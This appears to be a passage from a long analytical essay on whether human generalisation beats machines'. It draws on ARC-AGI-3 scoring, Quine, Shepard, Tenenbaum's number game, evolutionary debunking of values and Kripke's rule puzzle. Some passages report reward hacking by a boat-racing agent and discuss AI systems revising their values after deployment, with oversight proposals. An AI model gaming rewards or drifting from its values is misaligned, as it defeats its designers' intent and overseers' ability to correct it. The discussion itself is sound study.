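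People's expectations can also make them do worse. In another small game, 30 people saw a robot and a princess, assumed that the princess was the goal, and went straight to her. That ended the game, so they missed the rewards that the researchers had hidden in the empty space. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward. An experimenter can make people look quick or foolish by choosing whether the game matches their expectations.

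Commercial games are nearly always designed to suit people. Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games* quotes Julian Togelius, a computer scientist at New York University, and his colleagues, who write that well-designed games are "expertly tailored to human capabilities, intuition, and common sense". They propose a test in which a machine would have to win each of the 100 most popular games on Steam or Apple's App Store, without training on any of them, in about the time a person would need. By their own description of games, this test would favour people.

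Only some of these expectations, however, come from the conventions of games. Players expect keys to open doors and princesses to need rescuing because they share a culture with game designers. But objects also hold together outside games, and things that look alike often behave alike there too. Dubey and colleagues found that hiding these general regularities hurt players' performance more than hiding what particular objects meant. Infants also seem to learn the general regularities first. They have a primitive notion of an object by about two months and group things by similarity at three to five months, but usually take until 18 to 24 months to recognise individual objects quickly and accurately.

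A warehouse robot will work among solid objects that fall when unsupported, so a test without such regularities would not be a more neutral guide to how well it will do. The no-free-lunch theorems imply that no learner does well on average over all possible worlds, so we should expect people to do poorly in a world where the usual regularities are scrambled. The objection does narrow the comparative claim to generalising well in worlds with roughly the same regularities as ours.

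People kept their advantage even when the expectations stopped helping. In the smaller game, people made about 3,000 key inputs in just under a minute. At that rate, 20 minutes in the hardest version of the full game would be about 60,000 inputs. The learning program needed about 4 million for the smaller game. This comparison is rough, since the games differed and the players still knew that things fall and that the left arrow key moves a character left. It is also eight years old. Popular Science repeats a figure of four million interactions, apparently from the same experiment, to show how slowly machines learn new games, but more recent systems have made that figure a poor guide to their speed.

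### Tasks selected because people can solve them

The best-known recent evidence about unfamiliar games comes from ARC-AGI, a series of tests that François Chollet started in 2019. In the first two versions, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. One rule might be to fill every enclosed shape with red. The third version, released in March 2026, consists of small games on a 64-by-64 grid. The player can press a few keys and click on cells, but nobody explains the controls or the goal.

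The designers tried to remove the advantage that shared culture gives people. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the games contain no letters, numbers or recognisable pictures, and green never means "go". The designers do assume that players understand objects, simple geometry and basic physics, and can recognise when something is pursuing a goal. This assumed knowledge includes the general expectations that mattered most in Dubey's experiment.

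They then selected games by testing them on people. Ten members of the public tried each game at a centre in San Francisco. The foundation considered a game for the benchmark only if at least two of them, working independently, completed every level the first time they played it. A game that failed went back to its developer for changes. In all, 486 people made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games, and the final sets contain 135 games.

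The foundation reports that humans can solve 100% of the games. This filter guaranteed that figure, because it excluded any game that would have lowered it. The figure does not mean that a typical person can solve every game, or that any one person has. Participants got through about nine games in a 90-minute session. If exactly two people in ten had solved each game, the human figure would still be 100%, although the average participant would have solved only 20%. The true average is higher, since six or more people solved many of the games. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the series, reports that on the previous version, ARC-AGI-2, panels of people solved every task while the average individual scored 60%.

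A machine's percentage measures something else. The foundation compares the number of actions a machine takes on a level, a, with a human baseline, h:

score for a level = [the smaller of 1.15 and h/a]²

The baseline for each level is roughly the median number of actions among the people who completed it, so those who failed don't affect it. If the baseline is 10 actions, a machine that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. A machine scores zero on a level it doesn't complete, and later levels count for more. Scored the same way, ten people would average 60% if six matched the baseline throughout a game and the other four completed no levels.

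This affects how to interpret the scores, which have risen quickly. The best score at the March release was 0.50%, from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. In July Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16%. On 3 September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and as of early October 2026 this appears to be the best result under the foundation's standard conditions. It is well below 100%, but an average person might not score higher.

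Astra also scored 99.9% on the same day with a different *harness*. A harness is the software that connects a model to the game and controls what it can remember between moves. The standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* describes the different harness as a proprietary layer that rival developers cannot use. With this proprietary harness, Astra beat the human baseline on 96% of levels and took 51.7% fewer actions on average. The organisers said even a perfect score would not prove general intelligence, because the games are closed puzzles and much simpler than the real world.

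It is hard to say which harness gives the fairer comparison. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored three times as high when it could keep its reasoning from one move to the next and compress its record of the game. The human players could remember their reasoning between moves, so OpenAI has a point, although it also has an obvious interest in higher scores. The foundation worries that a harness can contain its designers' solutions. In its tests, a harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but left it at 0% on another.

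Filtering tasks by human success is reasonable because a game that nobody can finish may be broken, and we would learn little from a machine's failure at it. The filter also does not guarantee that machines will fail, as their progress since March shows. The foundation defines artificial general intelligence as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, so it is sensible to measure how far machines are from that with tasks that people can learn.

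The same filter makes the benchmark poor evidence for the comparative claim, which needs a measure defined without reference to people. Here people determine both which tasks count and what a good score is. The foundation also selects tasks that are hard for AI, since its technical report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), describes every version as "easy for humans, hard for AI". A laboratory could instead collect tasks that at least two of ten AI systems solve and that people find hard. Predicting how proteins fold might be one, as Buckner notes that a neural network outperformed people who had devoted their careers to it. Machines would score 100% because of how the tasks were chosen, so the score would be no evidence that they generalise better than people.

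### An inflated picture of human performance

Even a well-chosen task can mislead if researchers overestimate how well people do it. Buckner calls this bias *anthropofabulation*, which combines the assumption that human abilities define intelligence with an exaggerated view of those abilities. He draws the idea from research on animals, where some experimenters tested children on a familiar caregiver's lap but tested chimpanzees with strangers behind Plexiglas. He argues that they overlooked this difference because they assumed that human performance could not depend on such help.

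He finds the same mistake in complaints that AI systems exploit their rewards instead of doing what their designers wanted. One program playing a boat-racing game learned to circle and collect bonuses without ever finishing the race. Critics took this to show a lack of common sense. But people playing *Fallout 4* have spent twelve hours at a stretch building and dismantling tens of thousands of copper statues, because each one earned them a few experience points, and we say that the game's designers got the rewards wrong, not that the players misunderstood the game.

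Buckner also questions whether networks are always mistaken when they give strange labels to images designed to fool them. In a 2019 experiment by Zhou and Firestone, people looked at seemingly meaningless images and tried to guess, from a fixed list, which label a network had chosen, and they were very often right. The network had also been forced to pick from a list, whereas a person can normally say that a picture doesn't show anything. Ilyas and colleagues found that networks trained only on deceptive images could still classify ordinary photographs well, which means the features they relied on were real regularities that people overlook. If so, a network can generalise well by a measure that doesn't involve people and still give answers that people find absurd.

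*Anthropocentric bias* (2024), a paper on judging language models, describes a related double standard. Researchers tend to attribute a model's failure to a lack of ability, but they are more willing to explain a person's failure in other ways. The paper suggests that they do this because they reasonably want to avoid crediting machines with human-like abilities on weak evidence. ARC-AGI-3 contains a mild example. The foundation excluded sessions in which people rushed through the games with little effort, because it thought they had probably misunderstood the payment scheme. That is a sensible precaution, but a model that gives up scores zero, whatever the cause.

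How much Buckner's charge weakens the comparative claim depends on where the estimate of human performance came from. Sutskever's impression of what a fifteen-year-old understands is open to the charge, since he measured nothing. The vision experiments are much less open to it because they recorded the mistakes people actually made, and Thalmann and Schulz make human errors central to their account.

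Comparisons can also favour machines. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* points out that a test such as a medical licensing exam may measure ability well in people but not in a system that can memorise or find shortcuts. ARC Prize's staff suspect something similar happened with their earlier tests. When they gave Google's Gemini 3 a task as a grid of numbers, its reasoning used the right colour for each number, although the prompt mentioned neither the colours nor the name of the test. They took this as strong evidence that its training data contained a lot of ARC material.

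Buckner gives good reasons to distrust some popular comparisons, but he explicitly leaves open whether networks can transfer what they learn to radically different tasks, combine known parts in new ways, and tell causes from correlations. These abilities are central to the claim that people generalise better, and the claim is strongest for them.

### The dispute over human generality

In December 2025, two AI researchers argued in public about whether human intelligence is general at all. Yann LeCun, who was then leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, said on a podcast that people think of themselves as general but that this is "simply an illusion". He said people are bad at chess, for example, because they lack the memory to search through enough possible moves. Fast Company (2025) reports that he also argued in the interview that people are general only over the problems they can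 imagine, and that there are many others they can't imagine.

This argument extends the complaint about ARC-AGI's filter to everything people have thought of testing. If people can only write down problems they can conceive of, any list they write will make them look versatile. The argument is hard to refute or test, since nobody can produce an example of a problem that people cannot imagine.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was "just plain incorrect". The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that Hassabis accused LeCun of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent in the problems it learns from, as the no-free-lunch theorem implies. In his view, a system is general if its architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough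 time, memory and data. He said that human brains and the large models behind current AI both approximate such a system.

That defence does not support the claim that people generalise better than machines, because Hassabis puts brains and AI models in the same class. It also does not address sample efficiency, which measures how much data a learner needs. A learner that could master anything with unlimited data might still need far more of it than another learner does.

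Hassabis's answer about chess is more useful. He thought it remarkable that people with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess, science and the Boeing 747. An airliner is a long way out of distribution for such a brain, and whether it flies does not depend on human opinion. But Hassabis chose these examples because people succeeded at them, so they show how far human generalisation can reach but not how often it fails. People could state the problem of protein folding clearly long before they could solve it well, and nature determines the answer. Problems like that would make a fairer test of people and machines than a list of human inventions or a set of games that people have already completed.

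## Why human generalisation might be reliable, and where it fails

Experiments can show that people generalise well on the tasks the experimenters chose. To expect the same on other tasks, we need a reason to think that human habits of generalising fit the world. The usual reason is that natural selection shaped those habits. This is a much better reason to trust some kinds of human judgement than others, and some philosophers think it is a reason to distrust our judgements about moral values.

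### Quine's argument from natural selection

The best-known version of the argument is in W. V. Quine's *Natural Kinds* (1969), which holds that "every reasonable expectation depends on resemblance of circumstances". A child who has burned her hand on one stove avoids the next because she takes the two to be alike. She learns the word "stove" in a similar way, by noticing that the situation and the sound both resemble those of earlier occasions when people used the word. But any two things are alike in countless respects, and a white stove also resembles a white cupboard, so some respects have to count for more than others before any learning starts. Otherwise an animal fed for responding to a red circle would be no more likely to respond to a pink ellipse than to a blue triangle.

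An inborn sense of similarity is therefore an inductive bias, and it could easily have been a bad one. Quine argued that it is mostly a good one because creatures that kept drawing the wrong conclusions from experience tended to die before they could reproduce.

Natural selection can explain why human generalisation might be reliable only if three conditions hold. Our ancestors must have differed in their sense of similarity and passed some of those differences on to their children. Those who predicted better must have left more descendants on average. And the regularities that made their predictions come true must still hold in the cases where people now rely on the same sense of similarity.

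People may inherit dispositions to form standards of similarity, rather than the standards themselves. *Evolution Quotes* (2012), a blog that reproduces a passage from Quine's essay, suggests this change while roughly agreeing with him. The change would weaken the argument from selection. We would still have some reason to trust the standards that people develop in a normal upbringing, but less reason to trust those they develop in surroundings unlike any their ancestors knew.

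According to the passage in *Evolution Quotes*, Quine thought that a person's standards of similarity change as she matures, and that science eventually replaces them with standards far removed from the "immediate, subjective, animal sense of similarity". Colour matters a great deal to the sense of similarity people are born with, perhaps because it helped our ancestors tell good food from bad, but scientists have found that most of the important regularities in nature have little to do with colour. A whale looks like a fish, but a biologist who wants to predict how it feeds its young will do better to group it with bats.

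People can also discard groupings that lead to bad predictions, which gives human generalisation a second source of reliability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Epistemology* describes an approach in which natural selection produces and maintains the reliability of our senses and cognitive mechanisms, while trial-and-error learning and the succession of scientific theories are also selection processes. In subjects such as particle physics, which made no difference to our ancestors' survival, reliability has to come almost entirely from this second kind of selection.

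Defending induction with biology seems circular, since biologists rely on induction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard van Orman Quine* reports that Quine accepted this circularity because he thought there was no standpoint outside science from which to justify science. His argument will not persuade someone who doubts all induction, but it is more useful to someone who already accepts evolutionary biology and wants to know whether the human sense of similarity is better than an arbitrary one.

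The argument from natural selection is much less useful for showing that people generalise better than machines. If selection made human habits reliable by fitting them to the world, training on data from the same world might do the same for a machine's habits. *Notes on Quine's Natural Kinds (1987)*, written from the point of view of AI, suggests that successful AI requires researchers to evade the problem of why such habits fit the world, not to solve it. An engineer can adopt whatever measure of similarity works in tests without explaining why it works, but without an explanation she is less able to tell whether it will keep working when conditions change.

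### How far to extend a single case

Even with a good sense of similarity, a creature has to decide how similar a new case must be before an old lesson applies. The psychologist Roger Shepard (1987), in *Toward a Universal Law of Generalization for Psychological Science*, proposed that the tendency to generalise follows nearly the same curve whatever the subject. If g(d) is the probability that someone extends a response from one thing to another at a psychological distance d, then approximately

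g(d) = e^(−kd)

where k is a positive constant. If the probability halves over the first unit of distance, it halves again over the next.

Shepard's law is only partly true by construction. He inferred the psychological distances from the way people generalise, but those distances also have to fit together. Ten colours make 45 pairs, but a researcher placing them on a flat map can adjust only 20 coordinates. There might have been no map on which all the pairs followed one curve, or the curve might have had a different shape.

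He explained the shape using what he called a *consequential region*, the range of things that share some consequence. Suppose a bird eats a berry of a certain shade and falls ill. Some range of shades is poisonous, but the bird doesn't know where the range begins or ends. If the range has width s and is equally likely to lie anywhere that includes the first berry's shade, the chance that it also includes a berry whose shade differs from the first by d is 1 − d/s when d is less than s, and zero otherwise.

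The bird doesn't know the width either, so we average over the possible widths. If widths of 2, 4 and 8 are equally likely, the chance that a second berry is poisonous is 71% at a distance of 1, 42% at 2, 17% at 4 and 8% at 6. The chance falls steeply at first because a slight difference in shade may put the second berry outside a narrow range. It then falls more slowly because only the wider ranges can still include both berries.

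One natural assumption gives the exponential curve exactly. Suppose that widths follow an exponential distribution with mean μ, so that narrow ranges are more common than wide ones. A wide range is also more likely to include the berry that the bird happened to eat, in proportion to its width. Given that berry, the probability density for a width s is therefore (s/μ²)e^(−s/μ), and the average is

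∫ (1 − d/s) × (s/μ²) e^(−s/μ) ds, from s = d to infinity, = e^(−d/μ)

The bird does not need to do this calculation. Shepard suggested that evolution may have built the principles into animals, and some evidence from other species fits this. *Shepard's Universal Law Supported by Honeybees in Spatial Generalization* reports that bees that had found a reward at one place generalised to nearby places in line with the law, whether the places differed in distance from a landmark or in direction. Shepard and Kannappan showed in 1990 that the theory also predicts that the curve will shift towards the actual probabilities as a learner finds out which other cases share the consequence.

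The law is not unique to people, though. Bees follow it, and *Stimulus Generalization and Representation in Adaptive Network Models of Category Learning* derives approximately the same curve from a simple network that represents things by their features and pairs of features. More importantly, a creature can follow the law perfectly and still predict badly, because the derivation assumes that things with the same consequence lie close together in the creature's psychological space. If poisonous berries come in shades scattered across the spectrum, the bird's caution about similar shades will not help it. Similarly, a classifier that gives a lot of weight to backgrounds will place a husky on snow close to a wolf on snow. Shepard's mathematics explains how far to generalise within a space, but the reasons for trusting the space itself are still the ones Quine gave.

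### The number game

Some of the rules people find natural do not cover a single region of neighbouring cases. The cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum and his co-author Griffiths extended Shepard's idea into Bayesian models of cognition in 2001 (Marjieh, 2024). Tenenbaum had illustrated the approach with a game in which a computer has a hidden rule and draws random examples from the whole numbers from 1 to 100 that fit it. The player sees 2, 8, 16 and 64 and has to say which other numbers fit the rule.

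People infer that the rule is "powers of two", so they accept 32 and reject 17, although 17 is much closer to 16. "Even numbers" also fits the examples, but under that rule it would be a big coincidence for all four to be powers of two. The range contains 50 even numbers and only 6 powers of two, not counting 1. The table gives the probability of drawing these four numbers in this order under four rules, assuming the computer can draw the same number more than once.

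| Rule | Numbers it includes | Probability of the four draws | Compared with "powers of two" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even numbers | 50 | 1 in 6,250,000 | about 4,800 times lower |
| Powers of two | 6 | 1 in 1,296 | the same |
| Powers of two except 32 | 5 | 1 in 625 | about 2 times higher |
| Only 2, 8, 16 and 64 | 4 | 1 in 256 | about 5 times higher |

In the husky example, someone chose the photographs first and labelled them afterwards, so every rule that fitted the labels gave them the same probability. Here the examples are drawn from the numbers that fit the rule, so each draw has a probability of 1/50 under "even numbers" and 1/6 under "powers of two". The four draws together are therefore (50/6)⁴, or about 4,800, times as probable under "powers of two".

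The same reasoning favours "powers of two except 32" over "powers of two" by (6/5)⁴, or about 2 to 1. It favours a rule that includes only the four numbers already drawn even more strongly. If people went by the data alone, they would never generalise. They reject the smaller rules because of their prior. Someone who initially thought "powers of two" was 100 times as likely as the version without 32 would still favour it by about 48 to 1 after the four draws. But after 26 draws without a 32, the data would favour the exception by more than 100 to 1, which would outweigh her prior.

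In the game, this prior is right because a person wrote the rules, and that person learned much the same mathematics at school as the players did. If the computer had picked its set at random from all the possible sets of numbers, the prior would be worthless, because exactly half of the 2⁹⁶ sets that contain 2, 8, 16 and 64 leave out 32. A player's success at the ordinary game therefore shows that she can guess what another person had in mind, but not that her prior fits anything else.

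Outside the game, there is sometimes a better reason to prefer rules without exceptions. Suppose a biologist starts with one cell, lets every cell divide at the same time, and counts 2, 8, 16 and 64 cells on different occasions. She can be confident that there were 32 at some point, because the number doubles with each division and she knows of nothing that would cause an exception. In other subjects, such as English grammar, exceptions are common. A child who has learned to add "-ed" to verbs may say "goed", which follows the pattern but is wrong. This preference works well for the cells and badly for the verbs, so whether it is a good prior depends on what the learner is trying to predict.

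Natural selection probably can't explain the preference for powers of two, since our ancestors had little use for them. At most it could have favoured something more general, such as a liking for patterns with short descriptions and an ability to learn new patterns. The specific preference came from culture. Quine's argument doesn't support culturally learned preferences as strongly, because cultures are too recent and can too easily teach mistakes.

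### Survival, past conditions and straight lines

Selection favours animals that leave more descendants, and these are not always the ones with the most accurate beliefs. Suppose an animal loses 1 unit of energy by running from a rustle in the grass, and 100 by staying when the rustle is a predator. It does better to run whenever the chance of a predator is above 1%. If the true chance is 2%, an animal that treats every rustle as a predator will be wrong 98 times out of 100 and will still tend to outlive one that waits to be sure. Selection could have left people with similar habits, which are useful on average but wrong in most individual cases.

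The objection that evolution selects for survival rather than truth is a reason to check human generalisation where errors did little harm to survival, but it doesn't justify distrusting all of it. An animal still benefits from noticing that rustles go with predators and birdsong doesn't. If beliefs had nothing to do with survival, we would also have little reason to trust the biology behind the objection.

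A change in conditions is probably the greater problem. Selection could only favour habits that worked in the past, and those habits may not pick out the features that matter now. Thalmann and Schulz give the example of John Snow, who linked cholera outbreaks in London to the use of a particular well. People had plenty of evidence about who was falling ill, but the source of the water was only one of countless things that might have mattered. Once Snow had identified it, he could easily generalise to the well's next user.

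People also bring some biases to almost any new problem, including a preference for straight-line relationships over curved ones. In 2007 Michael Kalish, Thomas Griffiths and Stephan Lewandowsky studied this preference by passing a relationship between two quantities along a chain of people, each learning from the previous person's answers. The chains started from different relationships, including curved and random ones, but most ended with a straight line sloping upwards.

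Small distortions built up at each step until little of the original data remained. This makes the experiment a good way to detect a prior that people share, because the learners' bias stayed the same across chains that started from different relationships. The experiment also shows that agreement between people can be poor evidence that they are right, since people at the end of a chain that began with a curve agreed with each other but were wrong.

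A preference for straight lines is reasonable over short distances, since a small enough piece of any smooth curve is nearly straight, but it fails over longer ones. Suppose a quantity doubles every day, from 1 to 2 to 4 to 8. Someone who continues the last increase in a straight line will predict 12 for the next day, when the answer is 16. For four days after the 8, she will predict 24, when the answer is 128. Her rule is least accurate far from what she has seen, where she has nothing else to rely on.

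Thalmann and Schulz conclude that people generalise well by using efficient representations that suit the task, given how little information a person can process at once. This fits Quine's argument well, because it makes human reliability depend on how well people's biases suit the problem. A machine without the same limits on memory and attention might therefore do better with different biases, and copying the human ones could handicap it unnecessarily.

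### Evolutionary debunking of human values

An animal's survival depends on having roughly true beliefs about predators and berries, but it is harder to see why it would depend on having true beliefs about what is good. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, consider a family of arguments that begin from this difference. In an example they adapt from the philosopher Richard Joyce, you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discover that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief could still be true by coincidence, but you have lost your justification for it.

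In an evolutionary debunking argument, natural selection plays the role of the pill. The premises are that selection strongly shaped our values and that it does not track moral truth. The conclusion is that our values are unjustified, though not necessarily false. Joyce argues that an inborn capacity that evolved to foster cooperation can explain our values without any mention of moral truths. Sharon Street argues that we have no reason to think knowing moral truths would have helped anyone reproduce, so our values would be very unlikely to match them. Other philosophers apply debunking arguments to particular values. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, for example, argue that evolution undermines egoism but not universal benevolence.

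If these arguments are sound, Quine's reasoning cannot justify trusting an AI system that extends human values as people would. Our evolutionary history gives us some confidence in human predictions about predators, but it would give us none in human judgements about right and wrong. The system might extend attitudes that people have only because those attitudes helped their ancestors to reproduce.

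One reply, which Street herself accepts, is that moral truth depends on our attitudes. The history of table manners doesn't debunk the rules of etiquette, because people's attitudes make them the rules. If morality is like that, there is no independent truth that selection could have led us to miss.

Dale and Saad doubt that this reply removes the problem. If the moral facts are whatever people would conclude after reflecting with full information, that information would include the evolutionary history of their moral beliefs. People who believe that wasting food is always wrong, for example, might give up that belief if they learned its history. In that case, evidence about the history would be evidence against the belief, even though morality depends on what people think. So if reflective human judgement is the standard for AI systems, meeting it might require them to take debunking arguments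 into account.

They do not claim that debunking arguments succeed, and they call the arguments' standing extremely controversial. Some critics object that the same reasoning would undermine too many of our other beliefs. But a capable AI system might change its values in response to a debunking argument even if the argument is unsound. If it never encountered such arguments in training, it might behave well until it encountered one after deployment. Trying to remove every relevant premise from its training data would probably fail, because the premises are spread throughout the other material it needs to learn.

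Training the system to respond to debunking arguments is also risky. Suppose it learns to reject the belief that humans matter more than other animals because that belief grew out of tribal instincts. It might then reject other attitudes with the same origin, including justified ones about the importance of friends and family. The designers could not easily prevent this by having it imitate people, since experts disagree about which debunking arguments work and are often vague about the practical consequences.

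Dale and Saad conclude that designers should prefer systems that change their values too little in response to debunking arguments over systems that change them too much, because a wrong response could make almost any powerful system dangerous, while a correct one would not make a dangerous system safe. They also want overseers to be able to correct the system's mistakes, for instance by training it to ask for approval before any high-stakes action.

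Their own tentative proposal is a parliament of AI systems with different outlooks, which can act only when most or all of its members agree. In an illustration, three copies of GPT-4 play a utilitarian, a deontologist (who judges actions by duties and not only by results) and a defender of common-sense morality. They receive fabricated evidence that the human belief that early death is bad evolved for reasons unconnected to any moral fact. They then vote on whether to kill a person in return for a slightly larger budget. They don't know that the person is hypothetical, and one vote against is enough to prevent the killing.

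The hope is that an argument that misleads one member won't mislead them all. This is a conjecture, and three copies of one model playing different parts would test it only weakly, since they might share blind spots. The proposal does allow for members with different designs and training data. It also assumes that doing nothing is usually safe, which Dale and Saad admit is false in combat or on a motorway. Their caution also has a moral drawback if selection did leave serious errors in human values, because a system that is slow to revise those values will keep acting on the errors until someone corrects it.

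## The claim that people define what correct generalisation is

If the correct generalisation simply is the one people would make, nobody needs to ask whether evolution made people reliable, because they have nothing to be wrong about. The argument for this defining claim has four steps:

1. Any set of examples allows many extensions to new cases.
2. Nothing apart from people picks out one of those extensions as correct.
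3. What people mean by the label does pick one out.
4. So the correct extension is the human one.

The oatmeal example showed that the first step is true, and the numbers are far larger with pictures. *Magical Categories*, a 2008 blog post by Eliezer Yudkowsky about AI risk, considers black-and-white images of 256 by 256 pixels. There are 2^65,536 such images, and every way of dividing them into two groups is a possible rule. The argument therefore depends on whether people can narrow the choice to one rule, and whether anything else can.

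### What a label is about

Yudkowsky was replying to Bill Hibbard. In 2001, Hibbard had proposed training simple machines to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, then building what they learned into more intelligent machines as their basic values. Yudkowsky objected that such a machine might fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. Hibbard answered that a machine that intelligent would not be fooled by a molecular picture of a smile.

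Yudkowsky responded that telling two things apart is different from knowing which of them belongs under a label. Suppose a machine's training photographs include three smiles, labelled positive, and some frowns, cats, a car and a boat, labelled negative. These labels fit both a rule that counts molecular smiley faces as smiles and a rule that doesn't. Which rule the machine adopts depends on how it learns, but which one is correct, Yudkowsky writes, is "a property of your preferences". Someone sorting artworks might say that the Mona Lisa is obviously smiling, even though she is only paint. People with different purposes can therefore be correct in applying the same word, taught with the same photographs, to different things.

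This supports the third step for words like "smile", but another example in the same post supports it less well. Yudkowsky retells a story, which he warns may not be true, about a network that was supposed to find camouflaged tanks. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, so the network learned to recognise cloudy weather. It correctly labelled all 100 photographs held back from training, then did no better than chance on the Pentagon's own pictures. Because the researchers wanted to find tanks, the label referred to tanks and not to weather. But given that meaning, whether a new photograph showed a tank depended on what was in the forest, even if everyone who looked at the photograph missed the tank.

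What people mean by a label can therefore differ from how they would apply it. The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in 1975 that "gold" refers to whatever has the same underlying nature as the standard samples. If he is right, people who called pyrite "gold" were wrong by their own meaning, even if everyone around them agreed. For words like "gold" and "tank", people choose what the word means, but facts about the object determine whether it applies. The four-step argument works only if people's judgements determine that too, as they do for "smile" but not for "tank".

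Discussions of AI alignment can blur this difference. In one forum exchange, a commenter said that object recognition already learns human preferences about how to categorise images. Another replied that this could equally be called learning how people behave when they categorise images. Preferences and behaviour differ whenever a labeller makes a mistake. If a labeller who wants to find tanks overlooks a hidden one and labels the photograph "forest", she would have preferred the label "tank", but a classifier trained only on her labels learns from her behaviour.

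Critics of Yudkowsky's post have since asked a language model about the molecular smiley faces, and it answered as a person would. That counts against any suggestion that machines can't learn such a boundary from human data, although the model had learned from far more than a few labelled faces. It doesn't count against his claim about correctness, because the critics knew the model's answer was right only by its agreement with their own.

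### Where the meaning runs out

People sometimes don't know how to extend their own words. *Broadening the training set for alignment*, a forum post by a former researcher on neural networks as models of the brain, describes training a network to recognise forks. If the training set contains forks with three tines and forks with five, people have no trouble with a fork that has four, but they might wonder whether an object with two or six is really a fork. The post recommends adding such cases to the training set and thinking carefully about how the system should classify them.

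That advice treats whether the six-tined object is a fork as something for people to decide. If they have not yet decided, what they mean by "fork" doesn't settle whether the word applies to the object, and a network that labels it a fork has not made a mistake. The post adds that a network is always "generalizing exactly correctly according to its own internal standards", so its generalisation is poor only relative to what people hoped for.

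A supporter of the defining claim can accept this by saying that what people mean by a word rules out most ways of applying it but allows several. "Fork" has to include the four-tined object and exclude a spoon, but it can either include or exclude an object with six tines. This weaker claim is plausible for cutlery. It is less useful when the important cases are ones people haven't decided, as may happen when an AI system meets situations nobody has faced.

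A puzzle in philosophy raises doubts about even the easy cases. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein describes a pupil who has learned to write the series 2, 4, 6, 8 and continues it correctly up to 1,000. After that he writes 1,004, 1,008, 1,012, and when his teacher objects, he insists he is going on in the same way. His numbers up to 1,000 fit both his rule and the teacher's.

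Saul Kripke turned this into a problem about meaning in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose you have never added a number as large as 57, and someone asks you what 68 + 57 is. You say 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" you have always meant another operation, "quus", which gives the same result as addition when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. If so, you should have said 5.

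Your past sums can't show the sceptic which operation you meant, because they fit both. Reciting a rule for addition won't help, since he can reinterpret its words in the same way. Kripke also rejected the reply that you were always disposed to answer 125. He argued that you have no disposition to add numbers too long to read in a lifetime, and that people are also disposed to make mistakes in arithmetic. What you mean should determine the answer you ought to give, even when you would give a different one.

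If the sceptic is right, a person's past use of "fork" doesn't settle how to use it next, just as the labelled photographs didn't settle how to classify the husky on grass. The third step of the argument would then fail in every case, not only for odd cutlery. Kripke found a reply in Wittgenstein, which is that we say someone means addition by "plus" if her answers agree with the ones the rest of us are inclined to give.

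This suits the defining claim, but it has two drawbacks. A community's past answers are finite, like one person's, so there may be nothing that settles a new case until people respond to it. Designers could try to predict those responses, but the machine would have no existing answer to find. If the community defines the correct answer, it is also hard to see how the whole community could be wrong about a hidden tank.

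David Lewis suggested a different reply in 1983. He thought that some properties are more natural than others, whatever anyone thinks of them, and that a word refers to the most natural property that fits its use reasonably well. On this view, "plus" means addition because quus is less natural. Meaning would then settle new cases, but only with the help of a naturalness that doesn't depend on people, and the second step of the argument is that nothing apart from people can help settle them. So anyone who uses Lewis's reply to defend the third step has to give up the second.

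### Standards that do not mention people

The most obvious such standard is predictive success. If a forager generalises from a few mushrooms to a rule about which ones are safe, whether the rule is right depends on what happens to the people who eat them. She can't apply this test in advance, but the defining claim is about what makes a generalisation correct, and an outcome can make her rule correct before anyone knows what the outcome is. The second step of the argument is therefore false for mushrooms, protein folding and collapsing shelves.

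Predictive success depends more on people when the outcome is a human judgement. For example, a test of whether a classifier recognises smiles compares its answers with labels that people wrote. The classifier scores well by agreeing with those labels, so its score can't show whether anything besides people's judgement makes an answer correct.

We could in principle use simplicity to choose between rules even when no outcome will ever test them. But, again, a program's length depends on the language it is written in, or formally on the *reference machine*, the idealised computer that runs it. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, examined how much this choice matters.

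They consider a *universal prior*, which gives some probability to every computable hypothesis and generally gives more to those with shorter programs. For pure prediction, the choice of machine does limited damage. Any reference machine U can imitate any other machine V by means of a translation program of some fixed length c. If K_U(x) is the length of the shortest program that prints a sequence x on U, then

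K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c

for every x. The number of mistakes the predictor makes on a computable sequence is at most a multiple of K_U(x), so a change of machine adds only a fixed number to that limit. Over millions of predictions a fixed number hardly matters. But someone with 50 labelled photographs and one new case gets no useful guarantee from it, because the fixed number may be much larger than 50.

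The choice of prior can have permanent consequences for a system that acts. Leike and Hutter study AIXI, an idealised agent that uses a universal prior to choose the actions with the highest expected reward. They take an arbitrary policy (a fixed way of behaving) and imagine a world that seems ordinary while the agent follows the policy but never gives the agent any reward again once it deviates. They then construct a prior that gives this world a weight of 1/2 and the ordinary mixture of possible worlds a weight of ε/2, where ε is a small number.

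While the agent obeys, both hypotheses predict the same observations, so the ratio of their probabilities stays at 1 to ε, as it did for the two husky rules. If the highest possible reward is 1, the agent's expected reward from disobeying is at most ε/(1 + ε), or about 0.09 when ε = 0.1. Suppose the task is to predict a sequence of zeros and ones, and the policy gets one prediction in three right. The agent's expected reward from continuing to obey is about 0.33, so it never tries anything else, although tossing a coin would get half the predictions right.

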